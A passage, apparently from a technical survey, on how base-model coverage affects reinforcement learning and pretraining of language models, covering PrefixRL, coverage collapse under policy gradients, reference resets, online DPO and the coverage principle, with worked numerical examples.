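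MTSS works backwards from the last step. For each step, it keeps a core set of partial answers and next tokens about which its estimates were uncertain. It returns to each stored partial answer and generates two continuations with its current policy, one beginning with the stored token and the other with a fixed comparison token. It then fits θ_h to the difference in penalised reward. Next it runs the current policy from the stored points, finds the token whose features have the greatest width and adds it to the core set. After about dH² rounds, up to logarithms, at least one round must have reached nothing very uncertain, and MTSS returns the policy from that round. The KL penalty replaces an action gap, since with it errors in later steps affect the earlier estimates only to second order.

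The exact-path reward in the running example shows how strict the condition is. At β = 0.1, the right first action has a penalised value about 0.58 higher than the wrong one. After any mistake all continuations are worth the same, so right and wrong tokens differ in value only along the correct path. Features that could represent this for every possible correct path would need at least 524,288 dimensions at the last step alone, one for each partial answer of 19 tokens. The guarantee is polynomial in d, so it is of no use here. Good token-level coverage is therefore not enough, because the features must also carry information from one partial answer to another.

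The polynomial is large even with few features. With 10 features, 20 steps, β = 0.1 and an accuracy of 0.0025 (the largest shortfall the theorem allows at this β), the paper's settings require about 4 × 10^12 draws per generated token, ignoring logarithms. The token-level coefficient is 1.25. Foster and colleagues present the theorem as a proof of concept and expect that more work could tighten it.

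They also point out that a step can be larger than a token, for example a lemma in a proof. When each step is a single token, uniform sampling already keeps the token-level coefficient at most the size of the vocabulary. But there are astronomically many possible lemmas, so the base policy has to cover the good ones.

### When restarting is not enough

Without a condition like the one behind MTSS, starting from the middle of a task can help little. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets* studies a learner that can start episodes from a given distribution and knows a policy class containing the best policy. In its hard case, the policies are fixed sequences of actions that ignore the state. The learner needs a number of episodes exponential in H, even though the start distribution covers the states that every possible policy visits to within a factor of 4.

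The construction blocks the obvious strategy of working backwards. If an episode starts in the first half of the task, the reward is ½ or 0 with equal probability unless all the remaining actions that matter are correct, in which case it is 1 with probability ¼. To learn the right action in the middle, the learner would already have to know the whole sequence that follows. The learner gets no information from episodes that start in the second half, because their rewards have the same distribution whatever it does.

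A stronger form of coverage, in which the start distribution covers the next state after every action, reduces the exponent from H to √H. The algorithm that achieves this learns in blocks of √H steps, acting at random within each block, and its errors multiply only at the boundaries between blocks. For 100 steps, two actions and a coverage factor of 8, its guarantee contains the factor 16^20, or about 10^24. In these problems, observations almost never repeat, and each restart gives the learner a new random state. A language model can be restarted from exactly the same partial answer any number of times, so the lower bounds do not carry over directly to text.

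### Starting from solutions that already exist

PrefixRL, the method in *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026), samples the base model on each hard problem until one answer is correct, cuts that answer at several points, and appends each beginning to the problem. The model is then trained with outcome rewards on both the extended and the original problems. It is never updated on the tokens in the appended beginnings, since these would be very unlikely under its current policy and would destabilise the gradients.

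The search for the first solution still costs about C draws per problem, 87 in the 20-step example. PrefixRL spends them once, before training starts, or uses solutions left over from earlier runs. Under the assumption that some policy in the class reproduces all the collected solutions, Setlur and colleagues prove that a policy that is best on the mixed set of problems is also best on the original ones. They also bound the shortfall of a version of PrefixRL that uses natural policy gradient updates. After T updates with N sampled answers each, the shortfall is at most about

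√(KL(μ ‖ π_0)/T) + √(log(T|F|/δ)/N),

where π_0 is the base model, μ is the policy that reproduces the solutions and F is the class of candidate value functions. For a single solution with probability 1/C, the divergence is log C. To make the first term 0.05, the learner needs about 1,800 updates when C is 87 and 8,900 when C is 4.9 billion, ignoring constants.

They also prove that for some base model and reward, standard policy gradients fail almost surely unless the number of samples is exponential in H, while PrefixRL needs only polynomially many because it learns the right actions in reverse. The comparison favors PrefixRL because the standard learner does not see the solutions, so it shows mainly that access to a correct solution helps a great deal. Experiments are needed to determine whether starting from pieces of the solution is better than training on the whole of it.

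The PrefixRL experiments used 1,000 mathematics problems that Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model, failed in all 512 attempts after being trained to reason. The strongest competitor trained on the same solutions by supervised learning and then used ordinary reinforcement learning. At equal compute, including the compute used to find the solutions, PrefixRL's accuracy on the original training problems was more than 45 percentage points higher. PrefixRL reached the competitor's training reward with about half the compute. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition outside the training data, first-attempt accuracy rose from 38.2 to 61.3 percent. Supervised training on so few solutions made the competitor's outputs much less varied, which probably left it less able to explore.

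The theory does not explain the most striking result, which is that a model trained only on extended problems also improved on the originals, where it must produce the opening itself. Very long borrowed openings transferred more slowly but still helped after 800 training steps. A learner with a separate entry for each state could not do this, because practice from later states would leave its choices at earlier ones unchanged. The model was also not simply copying the openings. On one problem, the borrowed openings often mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and about 90 percent of the model's answers used it at first. Over training that share fell, while a different approach, rare at the start, became more common both with and without the borrowed opening.

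Setlur and colleagues also gave the Llama model openings sampled from Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. These worked about as well as the Llama model's own openings and took less computation to find, because Qwen3-4B solved the problems more often. The model that covers the correct answers therefore doesn't have to be the model that learns from them.

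## Whether coverage survives training

SpannerSampling draws from the base policy throughout training, and PrefixRL works from solutions collected at the start. Most methods in everyday use, including REINFORCE, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), GRPO and online DPO, instead draw each batch of answers from the policy they are training. After the first update, the base policy's coverage coefficient therefore no longer describes the data. What matters then is how often the current policy produces good answers. Two theoretical papers from 2026 seem to disagree about whether training raises or lowers that frequency.

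### How the second-best answer crowds out the best

In their November 2026 theory of policy optimisation, Huang and colleagues construct a problem with a single prompt. The best answer has a reward of 1, a second-best answer has a reward of 1 − 3ε, and about 1/ε wrong answers have a reward of 0. The base model gives the best answer probability 1/6 and the second-best 1/3, and spreads the remaining half evenly over the wrong ones. Its coverage coefficient is 6. With ε = 0.01, the second-best answer has a reward of 0.97 and each of the 100 wrong answers has probability 0.005.

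The policy has one adjustable weight per answer, and an answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its weight. REINFORCE with exact gradients changes the weight of answer y at each step by

α · π(y) · (r(y) − J),

where α is the learning rate and J is the policy's current average reward. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives the corresponding formula for problems with many states. The difference r(y) − J is the answer's advantage. The factor π(y) means that an answer learns in proportion to how often the policy already gives it.

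At the start, J is 0.49. The best answer has a larger advantage than the second-best, 0.51 against 0.48, but the second-best is twice as probable. The second-best answer's weight therefore rises by 0.16α in the first step, and the best answer's by only 0.085α. Each wrong answer is so rare that its weight barely falls. The wrong answers lose probability mainly because the second-best answer's weight grows, which also takes probability from the best answer. The table follows these updates for ε = 0.01 and α = 0.2, with no KL penalty.

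| Gradient steps | Average reward | Probability of the best answer | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 17% | 6 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 6.6% | 15 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.5% | 200 |
| 10,000 | 0.97 | 0.05% | 2,000 |

By step 10,000 the policy almost always gives the second-best answer, but a training curve would not reveal this because the average reward rises at every step. The best answer's weight grows by only about three millionths per step and would overtake the second-best answer's after something like 10^15 steps. On this problem, best-of-N with the true reward gets within 0.01 of the best score using nine draws from the base model.

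### The collapse theorem

Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse. Their Theorem 2.1 (unrelated to the theorem of the same number by Foster and his co-authors) covers every ε up to 1/64, every learning rate up to 1/5, and any weight β on a KL penalty towards the base model, including zero. If the policy reaches a shortfall of at most ε and stays there from step T onwards, then at some earlier step its coverage coefficient was of the order exp(1/(4√ε)), and T is at least

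exp(1/(4√ε)) / (630 · α · √ε).

Without the penalty the exponent grows to 1/(16ε).

The penalty discourages moving away from the base model, which covers the best answer well, but it may not prevent the collapse because it has to be weak for the learner to succeed. A policy within 0.01 of the best score must make the best answer at least twice as likely as the second-best, while the base model makes it half as likely. The penalised optimum multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by exp(0.03/β), which has to be at least 4, so β can be at most 0.022. At that β, an answer whose probability has fallen by a factor of 1,000 gets a boost equivalent to 0.15 of reward, and the gradient still multiplies this boost by the answer's tiny probability.

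The learner in the theorem fails because average reward is not a concave function of its weights. Sampling noise and interference between answers are not the cause, since the learner knows the exact gradient and has a separate weight for every answer. If average reward were concave, a small gradient at a moderate distance from the optimum would mean that the reward was nearly optimal. Here the best available guarantee bounds the shortfall in reward by the size of the gradient times the current policy's coverage coefficient, so a policy with poor coverage can have a tiny gradient and still be far from optimal.

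The explicit constants are loose. For α = 0.2, the theorem guarantees only one step at ε = 0.01, about 680 at ε = 0.001 and 57 billion at ε = 0.0001. The theorem is therefore strongest where a learner must distinguish two answers of nearly equal reward. The collapse does little harm if the second-best answer is good enough for the user.

Earlier work had found slow convergence for other reasons. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) proved in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* that policy gradient, even with exact gradients and a favourable start, can need a number of updates doubly exponential in 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Their proof relies on a task with many steps, whereas the collapse happens in a task with a single choice.

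Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, describe a related trap near policies that almost always give one suboptimal answer. To avoid it, they gate each term of the gradient by the product of the answer's advantage and its surprisal (the negative logarithm of its probability), so that rare good answers count for more. In the limiting version of the method for bandits, the escape time grows only with the logarithm of the initial ratio between the probabilities of the suboptimal answer and a better one. Their convergence proofs cover bandits and tabular problems. On an image-classification bandit, a neural network trained this way recovered from bad starting points faster than one trained with the standard gradient.

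### Resetting the reference

Huang and colleagues keep the ordinary gradient and change what the penalty refers to. Approximate policy mirror descent (APMD) repeats two steps:

1. Set the reference policy to the latest policy, π_t.
2. Train the next policy to maximise the reward minus β times the KL divergence from π_t, with β large.

A large β keeps each new policy close to the last one, but the reference moves with the policy, so the policy can still end up arbitrarily far from where it started.

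If the learner solves each round exactly, the formula for the penalised optimum gives π_{t+1} ∝ π_t · exp(r/β). After t rounds the policy is

π_t ∝ π_base · exp(t · r/β).

Each round multiplies an answer's odds by a factor that depends on its reward, not its current probability, so the best answer gains on every other answer in every round. On the problem with ε = 0.01 and β = 1, its probability rises from 17 to 40 percent in ten rounds. After 47 rounds it reaches 67 percent, enough to meet the target.

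The rate of convergence follows from the same formula. The policy after t rounds is exactly the one that maximises the reward minus β/t times the KL divergence from the base model. One candidate for that maximum is the base model restricted to optimal answers. It earns the best possible reward J*, and its divergence from the base model is log(1/p), where p is the probability that the base model gives an optimal answer. Since π_t scores at least as well as this candidate, and its own penalty cannot be negative,

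J* − J(π_t) ≤ (β/t) · log(1/p).

Averaged over prompts, the right-hand side is at most β · log(C)/t. With β = 1 and ε = 0.05, the 20-step running example with C = 87 needs 90 rounds. The 100-step example, with C = 4.9 billion, needs only about 450.

The derivation also shows that t rounds with a strong penalty end at the same policy as one round with a penalty 1/t as strong. But gradient steps on the single weakly penalised objective can pass through policies that no longer sample the best answer. With several strongly penalised rounds, each target is close to the current policy.

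### What inexact updates cost

A real learner solves each round only approximately, and errors can add up. Theorem 3.1 of Huang and colleagues states how accurate the rounds must be. If, after each of T rounds, the new policy's KL divergence from that round's exact target is at most

1 / (64 · C · T² · log(eT)),

then the final shortfall is at most β · log(2C)/T, almost the ideal rate. The policies also keep their coverage. On a fraction of prompts of at least 1 − 1/(2√log(eT)), every policy along the way gives an optimal answer at least half as often as the base model did.

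The proof tracks the square root of the probability that the policy gives an optimal answer. An exact update never lowers this square root, and an approximate one lowers it by at most the square root of the KL error on that prompt. For C = 87, β = 1 and ε = 0.05, there are T = 104 updates, and the allowed error in each is about 3 × 10^−9. Together, these errors lower the square root by about 0.006 from its starting value of 0.107. The coverage guarantee is limited to 79 percent of prompts because the errors may concentrate on a few of them. For C = 4.9 billion, the allowed error is about 2 × 10^−18.

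The tolerance has to shrink with 1/C because an error of a given size can wipe out an answer of about that probability. Poor coverage therefore still increases the total work. The number of rounds grows only with log C, but the work in each round grows with C.

For softmax-linear policies, the authors count that work in full. Let B be the length of the longest feature vector times the length of the weight vector that defines the reward, so that no reward exceeds B. They analyse a simplified PPO that draws one batch of answers per round, reuses it for many gradient steps, and corrects for the changing policy by weighting each answer by π/π_t, its probability under the current policy divided by its probability when drawn. With β = B, they show that these weights never exceed e^8 and that the round's target never gives an answer more than e^4 times the current policy's probability. These are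 large constants, but they don't depend on the base model or the accuracy. Each round then takes about one over the tolerance in gradient steps, or C · T², so T rounds take about C · T³. Since T is about B/ε, the total is about

C · B³/ε³ gradient steps and C · B³ · d/ε³ scored answers,

up to logarithms, where d is the number of features. On the collapse problem, this grows as 1/ε³, whereas REINFORCE with a fixed reference needs a number of steps exponential in 1/√ε.

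### Which methods the theory covers

The same argument applies to other ways of solving each round. Adding PPO's clipping, which caps the weights π/π_t, gives a bound on the number of samples for policies that are not softmax-linear, provided each round is solved well enough. In this analysis, the penalty makes the optimisation manageable and clipping limits the noise from large weights. It is not known whether clipping alone preserves coverage.

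KimiPO is a simplified form of the method used to train Moonshot AI's Kimi models. It uses least squares to fit log(π/π_t) to the reward minus the average reward. Subtracting the average introduces a bias, and correcting it requires a stronger penalty and therefore more rounds. Rebel-OnPolicy avoids the bias by fitting differences between two answers to the same prompt, as DPO does. The table gives the number of answers each method draws and scores, with B = 1, 10 features and ε = 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms.

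| Method | C = 87 | C = 4.9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with resets, no clipping | 7 million | 3.9 × 10^14 |
| KimiPO | 95 million | 4.6 × 10^17 |
| Rebel-OnPolicy | 700,000 | 3.9 × 10^13 |

SpannerSampling's guarantee for the 20-step task required 20,000 reward queries and 3.5 × 10^12 draws. The PPO variant needs 350 times as much feedback but only 1/500,000 as many draws. Like other passive methods, it uses feedback as well as computation to achieve coverage. Rebel-OnPolicy's total depends only logarithmically on the number of features, so its guarantee is still meaningful in the one-leaf tree with a single prompt, where the guarantees for active exploration were useless because there was one feature per answer.

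The theory simplifies practice by treating a whole answer as one unit, keeping the features frozen, and assuming that the reward is linear in them. In long texts, ratios between the probabilities of whole answers can be much larger than the proofs allow. Common practice also departs from the recipe. Huang and colleagues note that DeepSeek's training procedures and Nvidia's ProRL reset the reference periodically, and that the Kimi models use the current policy as the reference in every round. Other successful recipes drop the penalty. Many take only one to four gradient steps per batch, which falls far short of the accurate solution the theorem requires.

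The authors' simulation suggests a modest gain from resetting the reference. They used an easier version of the collapse problem, with a second-best reward of 0.8 and a base probability of 1/16 for the best answer. With exact gradients and a learning rate of 1, REINFORCE with a fixed reference first reached a reward of 0.99 at step 7,364. APMD took 2,911 steps when it reset the reference every 100 steps, and 520 when it reset every 10. Even on this problem, solving each round more accurately was slower overall.

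### Coverage that improves by itself

In January 2026, ten months before the collapse theorem, Kim, Yun and colleagues proved in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that coverage can improve during training without an exploration bonus. They study a version of online DPO in which the learner collects preferences on n new pairs of answers per round and fits the next softmax-linear policy to that batch alone. The reference is always the base policy, and the target is the penalised optimum for a fixed β.

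They measure coverage by features instead of probabilities. The coefficient is the smallest number by which one must multiply the variance of the features under the current policy so that it is at least their variance under the target, in every direction. If the current weights are within distance r of the target's weights, this coefficient is at most e^(2r). A learner that gets closer to the target therefore also gets better data. One round turns a distance r_k into a distance of at most

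r_{k+1} = √(κ · C(r_k)/n),

where C(r) is the worst coefficient within distance r of the target and κ collects constants.

Suppose the initial distance is 2.23, where the cap e^(2r) equals 87, and each batch has n = 174κ. After one round the distance is at most 0.71, which lowers the cap to about 4. The bound on the distance falls to 0.15 after two rounds and 0.09 after three. If all three batches came from the initial policy, the bound would be 0.41. With n = 15κ, the first round gives a bound of 2.4, which is larger than the initial distance, so the argument shows no improvement. Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle. Above a threshold batch size proportional to the initial coefficient, the distance shrinks by a constant factor per round, down to a floor that depends on n but not on the initial coverage.

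They also prove a lower bound for any method that learns only from preferences between the initial policy's answers. To get within distance ε of the target's weights, such a method needs about C/ε² preferences in the worst case. Online DPO needs about

max{R²/ε², C · log(R/ε)},

where R is the largest distance the learner allows for. With C = 4.9 billion and ε = 0.05, that is about 2 × 10^12 preferences for the offline method and 27 billion for the online one. Sampling from a changing policy removes the factor 1/ε², while the factor C remains, because the learner still has to find the rare answers in the first batch. The constants are also large. With 10 features and the 2.23 start, κ is more than a million.

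A second algorithm in the paper removes C from the number of preferences as well. It draws half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, chosen in advance to be informative about every feature direction, and needs only two rounds of about dR²/ε² preferences. Like XPO, it avoids C by using knowledge of the features, and computing the fixed distribution requires searching over all possible answers to each prompt.

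### What separates the two results

Online DPO in the January paper and REINFORCE in the collapse theorem both keep the base model as the reference policy, so the reference policy does not explain the difference. Huang and colleagues argue that online DPO is prone to the same collapse because it has the same solution as the penalised objective, but their theorem covers only gradient ascent on that objective.

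One difference is that Kim and colleagues let the learner fully minimise the DPO loss in each round. That loss is strongly convex for softmax-linear policies, so the learner can reach the minimum whatever path it takes. REINFORCE takes small steps on a non-concave function, and its path causes it to lose the best answer.

The target matters at least as much. The proof of coverage improvement assumes that the features vary by at least λ under the target in every direction, and the batch size grows with 1/λ. This assumption is natural for a moderate β, where the target still spreads its probability over many answers. In the collapse problem with ε = 0.01, β can be at most 0.022, and the target then gives each wrong answer a probability of about 2 × 10^−22. The theorem would require batches of more than 10^21 preferences. Its threshold also depends on the worst coverage of any policy within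 the allowed distance, including policies that have already collapsed, and not just on the coverage of the base model. The two theorems therefore apply to settings that hardly overlap. Coverage improves when the learner aims for a moderately penalised target with very large batches and solves each round fully, and it can collapse when the learner aims for the highest reward by small steps under a weak penalty.

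The papers disagree about reference resets. Kim and colleagues object that each reset applies the reward again, so after many rounds the policy gives only the highest-scoring answer and no longer matches the penalised target. Huang and colleagues want this result because their goal is the highest reward. Which view is right depends on how the answers are scored. With a proof checker, there is little reason to stop short of the maximum. With a learned reward model, repeated resets push the policy towards answers it scores too highly, much as Best-of-N does when N is too large.

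The experiments in the January paper provide only weak evidence on whether coverage survives training. Kim and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on general chat, using a learned reward model to score answers, and measured how often a separate judge preferred the model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo. With REBEL, which resets the reference each round, the win rate was 42.4 percent after three rounds and 41.7 percent after five. With a variant that subtracts part of the reward already incorporated into the policy, the win rate rose steadily to 42.6 percent. These gaps are small, and REBEL's penalty weight also changed over the first three rounds.

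The advantage of fresh answers was clearer. REBEL trained on a fixed set of answers reached only 33.1 percent, and DPO reached 43.5 percent with fresh answers and 41.2 percent with fixed ones. On a summarisation task, averaged over five runs, DPO with fresh answers improved in every round, while DPO on the first round's answers stalled and then declined. Improved coverage could explain this pattern, but win rates don't measure coverage, and fresh answers could help for other reasons, such as less overfitting to one batch.

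## Whether pretraining can supply coverage

The guarantees in the earlier sections assume coverage, meaning that the base policy already gives good answers a reasonable probability. Pretraining has a different objective, maximum likelihood, which raises the probability of each next token in a body of text or each next action in a set of demonstrations. *The Coverage Principle* examines when a model trained this way acquires coverage as a by-product.

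### Coverage for a given number of draws

C reduces coverage to one number, which a few very hard prompts can dominate. The coverage profile keeps more of the detail. For a target policy π and a model π̂, it is

Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = P[ π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N ],

where x is a random prompt and y is the target's answer to it. In the earlier 20-step example where 5 percent of prompts get no help from the base model, the profile is 1 up to N = 86, then 0.05 up to about a million, and zero beyond that. A learner that can afford to fail on 5 percent of prompts therefore needs only a few hundred draws.

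The error of Best-of-N closely follows the coverage profile. If Cov_M is at most one half and the scores are correct, Best-of-N with 2M · log(1/ε) draws falls short of the target by at most Cov_M + ε. For example, with M = 100, ε = 0.01 and Cov_M = 0.05, 921 draws give a shortfall of at most 0.06. For any model and target, there is also a reward on which Best-of-N falls short by at least half of Cov_2N. This reward is 1 only for answers that are at least 2N times as likely under the target as under the model, so N draws succeed at most half as often as the target does.

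No one knows the target for every future task during pretraining, so the paper measures coverage relative to the data distribution π_D and assumes that the data contain good answers. A bound on the model's coverage of correct answers follows from its coverage of the data and the share of the data that is correct. For example, if one in ten answers in the data is correct and the model's profile relative to the data is 0.002 at N = 100, then its profile relative to the correct answers is at most 10 × 0.002 = 0.02 at N = 1,000.

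### What the pretraining loss predicts

Maximum likelihood minimises the KL divergence from the data distribution to the model, so it is natural to ask what a small divergence implies about coverage. Let W be the ratio π_D/π̂ for an answer drawn from the data. The divergence is the average of log W, and the profile is the chance that W is at least N. Because 1/W averages at most 1 over the data, the average of log W − 1 + 1/W is no larger than the divergence. This quantity is never negative and increases with W above 1, so Markov's inequality gives

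Cov_N ≤ KL / (log N − 1 + 1/N) ≤ KL / log(N/e).

To push the right-hand side down to ε, N has to be about exp(KL/ε), which is exponential in 1/ε. The bound is nearly exact for some pairs of distributions, but it can be far too large for a particular model. Suppose the data always contain the correct path in the 20-step running example. The divergence of the 0.8 policy is then log 87, about 4.5, and for ε = 0.05 the bound gives about 10^39 draws, when the true number is 259.

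The forecast gets worse for longer answers, because an answer's divergence is a sum over its tokens. The paper constructs a class of single-feature models for which any learner that outputs a model from the class has, with probability at least one quarter, a divergence of at least H/(4n) after n training examples. Even a well-trained model can therefore have a large divergence on long answers, in which case the bound gives no useful information about its coverage.

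The divergence can also be infinite while coverage is good. Suppose a prompt has two answers, and the second has probability 0.001 in the data. After 500 examples, there is a 61 percent chance that the second answer has never appeared. The maximum likelihood model then gives it probability zero, which makes the divergence infinite. The profile is still only 0.001 at every N, because that is how often the data would produce the missing answer. With several thousand examples, the model's estimate is very likely to be at least half the true probability, so the profile is zero above N = 2. Either way, the profile is at most of order 1/n. This bound is useful only if the task resembles the data. If only the second answer is correct for the task, the combination rule multiplies the error by 1,000, which leaves no guarantee.

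### Why coverage is easier to learn

Theorem 4.1 of *The Coverage Principle* extends the two-answer example to general model classes. Let K(α) be the number of models needed so that every model in the class is within α of one of them in the log-probability of every answer. If the class contains the data distribution and N is at least 8, the maximum likelihood model has, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to constants,

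Cov_N ≤ (1/log N) · min over α of { log K(α)/n + α } + ( log K(c · log N) + log(1/δ) ) / n,

where c is a small constant. The first term measures the class at fine resolution and shrinks as N grows. The second needs only a crude resolution of about log N and accounts for answers that the data happen to miss. Neither contains an explicit factor of H, and the paper shows that maximum likelihood cannot avoid either term in general.

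The proof compares the model's likelihood with that of the true distribution. If a model gives some share of the data's answers at most 1/N of their true probability, roughly the same share of the training examples will be such answers, and on each of them the model's log-likelihood will be at least log N below the true distribution's. The model could offset this only by scoring higher than the true distribution on the other examples, and a concentration bound limits how much higher it can score there. A maximum likelihood model scores at least as well as the true distribution on the training set, so the share of badly covered answers must be small. The proof needs no upper limit on how badly the model does on those answers. Bounds on the divergence do need one, which is why they depend on length.

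For models that are linear in 10 features of length at most 1, with 10,000 examples and N = 100, the bound is about 0.6 percent for answers of 100 tokens and 1.2 percent for answers of 10,000 tokens, ignoring constants. The lower bound on the divergence grows by a factor of 100 over the same range. When the number of features is unlimited, the expected profile is at most about

√(σ²/(n · log N)) + B²/n,

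where B is the maximum length of the feature vectors for weights of length at most 1. The quantity σ² adds up, over the tokens of an answer, how much the features vary given the tokens before. It acts as an effective length, since tokens that are nearly certain from their context add almost nothing.

In one experiment, transformers learned to find a path through a graph arranged in 8, 16 or 24 layers. In 94 percent of the graphs, only one path was possible. In another 5 percent, half of the layers offered two usable nodes, and the choice between them followed a rule involving every usable node in the graph, which the models could not learn from the examples they had. At the end of training, the divergence grew in proportion to the number of layers, but the coverage profile did not change with depth. A model that guesses evenly on these harder graphs would add 0.14 to the divergence with 8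 layers and 0.42 with 24, while the graphs never contribute more than 0.05 to the profile. Yet an even guess among the paths of a harder 24-layer graph succeeds only once in 4,096 tries.

### Training methods and choice of checkpoint

The theorem assumes that the learner finds the best model in the class. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each example, can do worse. For every constant step size, the paper constructs a linear problem on which the profile stays above a constant times H/(T · log N), capped at 1, throughout T steps. Some prompts in this problem produce gradients that grow with the length of the answer, which makes large steps unstable. Others produce small gradients, so the model learns them slowly unless the steps are large.

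Dividing each gradient by its own length plus a small constant removes the dependence on H. The gradient has to come from a batch of examples, because normalising the gradient of a single example introduces too much bias. However, the number of examples then grows as 1/ε³, instead of the 1/ε² that full maximum likelihood needs. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu obtain a similar gain without batches under their margin assumption. The paper suggests, but does not prove, that the commonly used optimiser Adam may benefit in the same way because it also rescales gradients.

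More training can also reduce coverage. In a second graph experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a transformer on graphs with four valid paths each. The data followed one parity rule on 90 percent of the graphs and the opposite rule on the other 10 percent, and the model could not learn to tell the two kinds apart. The divergence fell throughout training, but coverage improved at first and then worsened, as the model fit the common rule better while fitting the rarer one worse.

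A simplified version with one path for each rule shows the trade-off. The first model in the table gives the two rules equal probability, and the second gives each rule a probability equal to its frequency in the data.

| Model's split between the rules | KL divergence | Success in one draw | Success within eight draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 0.69 | 50% | 99.6% |
| 90–10 | 0.33 | 82% | 95.7% |

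The second model has the lower pretraining loss and is better for a user who draws one answer. The first model is better for Best-of-8, and for the same reason, an earlier checkpoint may be a better starting point for reinforcement learning.

The paper proposes choosing among checkpoints with a tournament on held-out data. For each pair, the learner counts the examples to which the rival gives at least N times the candidate's probability. It then picks the candidate whose highest count against any rival is lowest. The learner doesn't need to know the data distribution. With N = 100, one version of the guarantee bounds the winner's profile at 1,000 by a constant times the sum of the best checkpoint's profile at 10, an allowance of 0.1, and a sampling error that shrinks as 1/n. A second tournament removes the allowance by also comparing the models on answers the candidates generate, but it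 needs a checkpoint that is close to the data distribution on every answer. In the experiment, the first tournament chose checkpoints that did better under Best-of-N than the checkpoint with the lowest divergence.

### The prompts that the data miss

The hard graphs suggest a less favourable reading of the same theory. A profile of 0.05 may be a small average error, but the base model gives little help to a learner that wants to solve those last prompts. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove in Theorem 12 that pretraining cannot always do better. For any pretraining method that outputs a linear token-by-token model, there is a distribution of prompts that satisfies their margin assumption with margin γ and on which the method fails if it has too few labelled examples. With fewer than a constant times 1/(γ²ε) examples, the model gives the correct answer probability at most A^−H, no better than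 uniform guessing, on a fraction ε of the prompts.

The proof uses two equal groups of prompts, one common and one rare. The correct answer to each prompt is either all ones or all twos, chosen by a fair coin flip. The features encode only the prompt and the latest token, so with two tokens the model must give "one" the same probability q at every step. The all-ones and all-twos answers then have probabilities q^H and (1 − q)^H, the smaller of which is at most 2^−H. If the prompt never appeared in the data, the data do not determine which answer is correct, and half of the time it is the less likely one.

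For γ = 0.1 and 10,000 examples, the 25 rare prompts have a combined probability of 0.00125, so each appears in the data 0.5 times on average. Prompts missing from the data make up at least half of that probability, and the model gets the coin wrong on half of those. This puts the correct answer out of reach on at least one prompt in 3,200. With several times 1/(γ²ε) examples, up to logarithms, SGD with an adaptive learning rate brings the overall error below ε. In this worst case, pretraining either fails to cover the hardest prompts or solves them, which leaves almost nothing for reinforcement learning with outcome rewards to add.

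The result agrees with *The Coverage Principle*. When each prompt has a single correct answer, the profile at N is the share of prompts on which the model gives that answer a probability of 1/N or less, and the likelihood quantile is its inverse. Theorem 12 therefore implies that the profile can stay at about 1/(γ²n) for every N up to A^H. The upper bound for unlimited features gives almost the same figure. The data's answers are certain, so σ² is close to zero, and a margin of γ makes B about 1/γ, up to a logarithm. This leaves only the B²/n term, which does not shrink as N grows. One paper treats this term as a small error, while the other studies what is needed to go below it.

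Two features of the construction limit what it implies for real models. First, the prompts have nothing in common, so learning one answer never helps with another. Second, the theorem requires the learner to output a single set of weights, so it cannot randomize between sets, even though the data leave only two candidate answers for each unseen prompt. A learner that kept two sets of weights, one for each candidate, and picked one at random before writing would answer every unseen prompt correctly with probability one half, so two draws would be enough on average.

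### Rare worked solutions

A dataset can also cover every prompt but contain few good answers. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) study the parity of d bits, which is the product of the bits when each is written as 1 or −1. A fraction p of the training examples are worked solutions that write out each partial product in turn, and the rest give only the final answer. Learning to predict the parity in one step probably takes a number of examples exponential in d, but each step of a worked solution is easy to learn.

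They prove that a linear token-by-token model trained with SGD writes a correct worked solution with probability about p, the frequency of worked solutions in the data. Otherwise it guesses the answer and is right half the time. The model gives every answer in the data at least about half its true probability, so its coverage profile is zero for N clearly above 2. But greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, can still do no better than chance. The first bit is always the most probable first token, because every worked solution and half of the short guesses begin with it. The model then continues with probability 2p/(1 + p) and stops with probability (1 − p)/(1 + p), so continuing is more probable only if p is above one third. At p = 0.25, the probability of stopping is 60 percent, so greedy decoding always stops after the first bit.

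Reinforcement learning fixes this quickly. Tsilivis and colleagues analyse STaR, which samples answers from the model, keeps the correct ones, trains on them and repeats. The filter keeps all of the worked solutions but only half of the guesses, so the odds of a worked solution double in each round. Crossing the threshold takes one round from p = 0.25, six from p = 0.01 and 19 from p = 0.000001. The number of rounds is logarithmic in 1/p, but the learner must draw about 1/p answers to see one worked solution, so the work per round grows as a polynomial in 1/p. This is the usual dependence on coverage, except that 1/p depends on the dataset and not on the length of the solution.

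Transformers showed the same pattern, including the threshold near one third. With 50 bits and p = 0.25, a model was still at chance after more than ten million training sequences, and a short run of GRPO then brought it to full accuracy. If GRPO started too early in pretraining, the answers became longer but not always correct. In multiplication of two 5-digit numbers with p = 0.25, accuracy rose from almost zero to 100 percent. With 7-digit numbers and p = 0.1, none of three pretraining runs learned the worked solutions, and reinforcement learning could not help. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters was fine-tuned on GSM8K with worked solutions in only 5 percent of examples. During reinforcement learning, it also caught up with a model trained on complete solutions. This result is harder to interpret because the model had probably seen many worked solutions before the experiment.

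### Keeping the demonstrator's actions likely

Robot learning usually starts from a small set of demonstrations, so missing actions are a more pressing problem there. Behavioural cloning, the standard method, trains a policy to reproduce the demonstrator's actions. With finitely many states and actions, the policy plays each action as often as the demonstrator did in that state, and no method that lacks reward information has a better worst-case rate. But the policy gives probability zero to any action that the demonstrator would sometimes take in a state and happened not to take. The same problem arises in the two-answer example, but here later practice has to discover the missing action.

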